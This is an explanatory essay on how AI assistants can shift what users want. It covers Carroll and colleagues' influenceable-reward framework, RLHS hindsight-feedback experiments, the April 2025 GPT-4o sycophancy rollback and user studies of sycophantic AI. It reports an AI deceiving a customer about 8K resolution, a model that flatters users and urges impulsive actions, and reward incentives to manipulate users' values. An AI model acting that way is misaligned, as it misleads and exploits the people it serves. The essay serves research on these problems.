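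An assistant could use the user's immediate approval as its standard, which is easy to collect. But someone who has just received a polished draft doesn't yet know whether the committee will like it, or whether they could write the next one alone. Approval given after the consequences are known avoids this problem, but it requires waiting, and the assistant may have changed the user's judgement in the meantime. Preferences the user showed before the assistant did anything can't have been influenced by it, but they may be the preferences of someone who had never seen an outline. Finally, the standard could be the preferences the user would have formed without the assistant. These allow for growth, but nobody can observe them, and they leave out whatever the user could only have learned from the assistant.

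### When changing the user pays better than serving them

Suppose the writing user values an outline from the assistant at 0.9 and a draft at 0.2 because they want to become a better writer. Suppose also that getting ten drafts in a row would end that ambition, and that they would then value a draft at 1.0 and an outline at 0.3. Their values would really have changed, and they would be content with the change.

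An assistant that maximises satisfaction, as the user feels it at the time, compares two totals over T sessions:

- always outlines: 0.9 × T
- always drafts: 0.2 × 10 + 1.0 × (T − 10) = T − 8

Drafts have a higher total score than outlines once T exceeds 80. Over 100 sessions, drafts score 92 and outlines 90, although by the user's initial preferences 100 drafts would score only 20. An assistant trained to maximise total satisfaction can learn to provide drafts without deceiving anyone, if training includes enough drafts in a row for the higher total to appear.

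If the user's final judgement is used to rate the whole period, changing the user becomes advantageous even sooner. A user who has come to love drafts rates 100 of them at 100, while a user who has kept their ambition rates 100 outlines at 90. By this standard, drafts already score higher over ten sessions.

### Reward functions that an assistant can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general form. At each moment the user is in a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate things, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action a by the AI system can change both the outside world s and the user:

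(s_t, θ_t) and a_t lead to (s_(t+1), θ_(t+1)) with some probability.

Every R_θ assigns a value to any action, including one taken while the user is in a different state. The ambitious writer therefore has a view about what should happen to the contented writer, and vice versa. If no single way of acting is best under all the reward functions the user could come to have, the model alone doesn't determine what the assistant should do. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

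They say that an assistant influences the user if the user's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the assistant had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it influences the user. When the objective is the user's satisfaction at the time, they prove that this incentive appears in a broad class of cases where the user has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. The incentive appears if the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, and the assistant plans far enough ahead. In the writing example, the average is 1.0 after the change and 0.9 without it.

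Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the writing user over 100 sessions, assuming the user would keep their ambition if left alone.

| Objective | What rates each session | Choice here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's reward function at that session | Drafts | Rewards changing the user if there is time to profit from it |
| Final reward | The user's reward function at the end | Drafts | Rewards any change that makes the user easier to please |
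| Initial reward | The user's reward function at the start | Outlines | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The reward function the user would have had by then without the assistant | Outlines | Gives up on helping the user's values improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the assistant may not alter how the user's reward functions develop | Outlines | May leave the assistant little it is allowed to do |
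| Myopic reward | As for real-time reward, but looking only one session ahead | Outlines | Less capable, and still rewards influence that pleases at once |
| Privileged reward | A reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the reward functions, each of which must rate the result at least as high as having no assistant | Depends on what having no assistant is worth | Often allows only inaction |

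The objectives that favour outlines seem to protect this user. If we swap "draft" and "outline" throughout the example, the user starts out wanting finished text, and ten outlines in a row would give them a lasting taste for writing. The numbers are the same, so the objectives that protected the ambitious writer now keep this user on drafts forever, while real-time and final reward favour outlines, which many people would call good teaching.

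Carroll and colleagues compare two cases. In one, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he would hate beforehand and demand afterwards. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch, which she resents at first but wants once she has more energy. Both people initially rate being left alone at 10 and the intervention at −100. Afterwards, they rate being left alone at −100 and the intervention at 100. Intervening three times therefore scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving the person alone three times scores 30. A formula that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but not convert Bob needs a reason from outside the model.

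Keeping one reward function fixed doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that keeps optimising his initial reward function encourages him to become a poet, and he then rates that life at −10 per step. Shorter planning helps only in some cases. It protects the ambitious writer, because the first draft lowers the reward by 0.7 and the benefit comes much later. But clickbait pleases people immediately and erodes their trust afterwards, so a system will avoid it only if it plans far enough ahead to account for the lost trust.

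Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already resemble some of these objectives, though the match depends on simplifications. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come close to real-time reward. Training a reward model once and then optimising it can amount to initial reward. A personalised reward model fitted to a newcomer's first weeks could therefore keep optimising for the newcomer's early mistakes. Asking people to compare finished responses is closer to final reward, because the responses can influence how people judge them.

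Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ, so a user's "reward function" changes in their sense even if the user only discovers how good outlines are. They think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change of reward, but doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice.

A system can also change its users without any incentive to do so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that assumes its users' preferences are fixed when they are drawn towards whatever it recommends. They show that the recommender can still learn the population's preferences under certain conditions, so accurate predictions are not evidence that it has left those preferences unchanged. Recommenders that explore less can polarise their users. If the writing user's preferences shift in the same way, an assistant that stops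 offering outlines would lose evidence about the user's preference for them, and its steady supply of drafts would also make drafts more attractive.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Researchers can measure how far a user's approval now differs from their approval later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature. The chatbot saw the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the lowest such price was $400 gave 0.8.

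The chatbots were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two services was better, in 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. It judged either straight after the conversation or after making its decision and seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the required resolution. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none of them had it.

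Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other in ten scenarios. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the conversation | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
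| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by ratings given at the end of the conversation would have found them about equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings showed no significant correlation with true utility.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. Exaggerating no longer helps if the outcome comes from a simulator that never receives the chatbot's claims. The simulator may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't exploit its errors by changing what it tells the customer.

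This is good evidence that hindsight corrects false beliefs about consequences. It doesn't show that hindsight protects against a change in values, because the experimenters told participants what they needed, and those needs didn't change. The theory also assumes fixed preferences. The writer who has lost their ambition would approve of 100 drafts in hindsight, even with full knowledge of the consequences. It would also be hard to simulate whether months of drafts leave someone unable to write alone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough for long and complicated chains of consequences.

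### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described sycophancy in language models, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 it appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

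The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Users' stored memories also made the effect worse in some cases. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings, so the size of their contribution remains unknown.

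The decision to release the update also relied on immediate approval. A small number of users had tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. None of its tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI later promised to add such tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when users' ratings were good.

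In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This should help with answers that users later regret. But it does not resolve the writing example, where long-term satisfaction favoured turning an ambitious writer into a contented one.

### How use changes what people want from an assistant

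Since then, researchers have begun to measure effects on people as well as on the model. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference also appeared among people who had initially preferred a human.

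Most of the difference seems to come from people who talked to a human and moved towards humans, rather than from people who moved towards the AI. The group sizes in the statistical tests imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had picked the AI beforehand. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so it can't measure each effect separately. It does show that whoever decides which experience a person gets also affects what that person chooses next.

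Some of this was learning. People who asked for a human but got the AI later rated its emotional support as highly as people who asked for the AI had expected to rate it. They may have wanted the same thing from a conversation all along and changed their minds about who could provide it.

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This makes it less likely that the effect is a passing reaction to one pleasant chat.

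*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of approval more directly. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, or had no AI conversations. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed by 0.37 points, on a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to ask it for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family. People who talked to the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70). Both effects were small, and people spent no less time with others.

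In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objective advice. An assistant that treated this choice as final would give most people the style that lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial. Whether that would be wrong depends on how much each person values feeling understood. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask participants to choose again after three weeks with full knowledge of the effects.

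Personalisation may matter less than one would expect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Depending on the condition, the model knew nothing about them, remembered earlier conversations, or had a profile based on a survey. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed, though personalisation made some difference to how people sought advice and shared information. Everyone talked to an AI and answered similar questions every day, so some of the change over time could come from the repeated surveys. Five days is also short, and Akbulut and colleagues personalised the model through its instructions instead of training it on each person's approval.

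### Telling teaching from manipulation

Responding to such findings with a total ban on influencing preferences would prevent assistants from teaching, because all teaching changes what people want. A good writing teacher hopes students will come to care about things they didn't notice before, and someone who sees a therapist may want their present reactions to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A ban would also forbid the exposure that helps users discover their tastes, at least if a discovery counts as a change. And since any choice of content has some effect on the user, even an assistant that never offers outlines influences them.

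So the assistant needs a test that separates legitimate from illegitimate influence. The most careful test Carroll and colleagues propose is ParetoUD. Under every reward function the user could come to have, the assistant's behavior must score at least as high as the assistant's absence. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that no other passing policy improves on under every reward function.

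How much the test allows depends on how well off the user would be without the assistant. If writing alone is worth 0 to both the ambitious and the contented writer, always giving drafts and always giving outlines both pass, so the test doesn't protect the ambition. If writing alone is worth 0.5 to both, the assistant has to mix drafts and outlines, with outlines making up between 43% and 71% of the mix. At 0.7, no mixture satisfies both, and the assistant must do nothing. The test also gives a veto to every version of the user that the assistant could bring about, so if the system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of Bob has a say in how the system treats him.

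Another test is what the user would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It handles ignorance well, since the user who took drafts without knowing how useful outlines were would clearly want to be told. But nobody can put a user into that state and ask, so the assistant or its designer has to guess. A designer who is sure that everyone should want to write well can conclude that any user would want to. Even two fully informed versions of the same user might disagree.

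The assistant could instead ask people which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate changes from one reward function to another, though their model can't express such ratings directly. A user could then say that they want to acquire a taste for outlines but not lose their wish to improve. Asking respects the user more than relying on a designer's guess. However, people can't foresee every change, and an assistant that can alter what they want can presumably also alter which changes they welcome.

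It may also help to judge influence by its method instead of its result. Lying about a television's resolution is wrong whatever the customer comes to think of the television. A rule against deception and coercion would exclude many of the worst cases without requiring a theory of which self is right. But it wouldn't exclude the ten drafts, each of which could be honest and exactly what the user asked for. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human, and five minutes of conversation still affected their next choice.

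### What a trial could settle

A trial could test whether training an assistant on people's approval changes what they value, beyond the effect of using an assistant at all. Researchers would randomly assign people to an assistant trained on their immediate approval, one trained on their approval weeks later, one that never learns from their feedback, or no assistant. Participants would first record what they wanted and which changes they would welcome or dread. After several months, the researchers would withdraw the assistants for a while, give everyone the same experience of drafts and outlines, and tell them accurately how each affects their writing. Differences between the groups that lasted after this would be better evidence of changed values than those that disappeared, which would probably have been habits or false beliefs. None of the human studies above ran such a trial. Ibrahim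 and colleagues set the AI's style through instructions, and participants in the shopping study used chatbots that had already been trained.

Suppose the trial found that people with the approval-trained assistant came to want drafts and still wanted them when fully informed, but had said beforehand that they would dread this change. More data would not decide whether the assistant had wronged them. One could side with the earlier self because the assistant hadn't shaped it, or with the later self because it has to live with the result. Carroll and colleagues see a trade-off between doing only what every version of the user accepts, which may mean doing very little, and deciding that certain kinds of influence are acceptable, at the risk of being wrong. They also warn that the companies making such decisions often have economic interests that conflict with their users' well-being.

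Users can make part of the choice themselves by giving instructions in advance. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Even with a perfect record of both requests, the assistant must decide whether to follow the earlier one or the later one.
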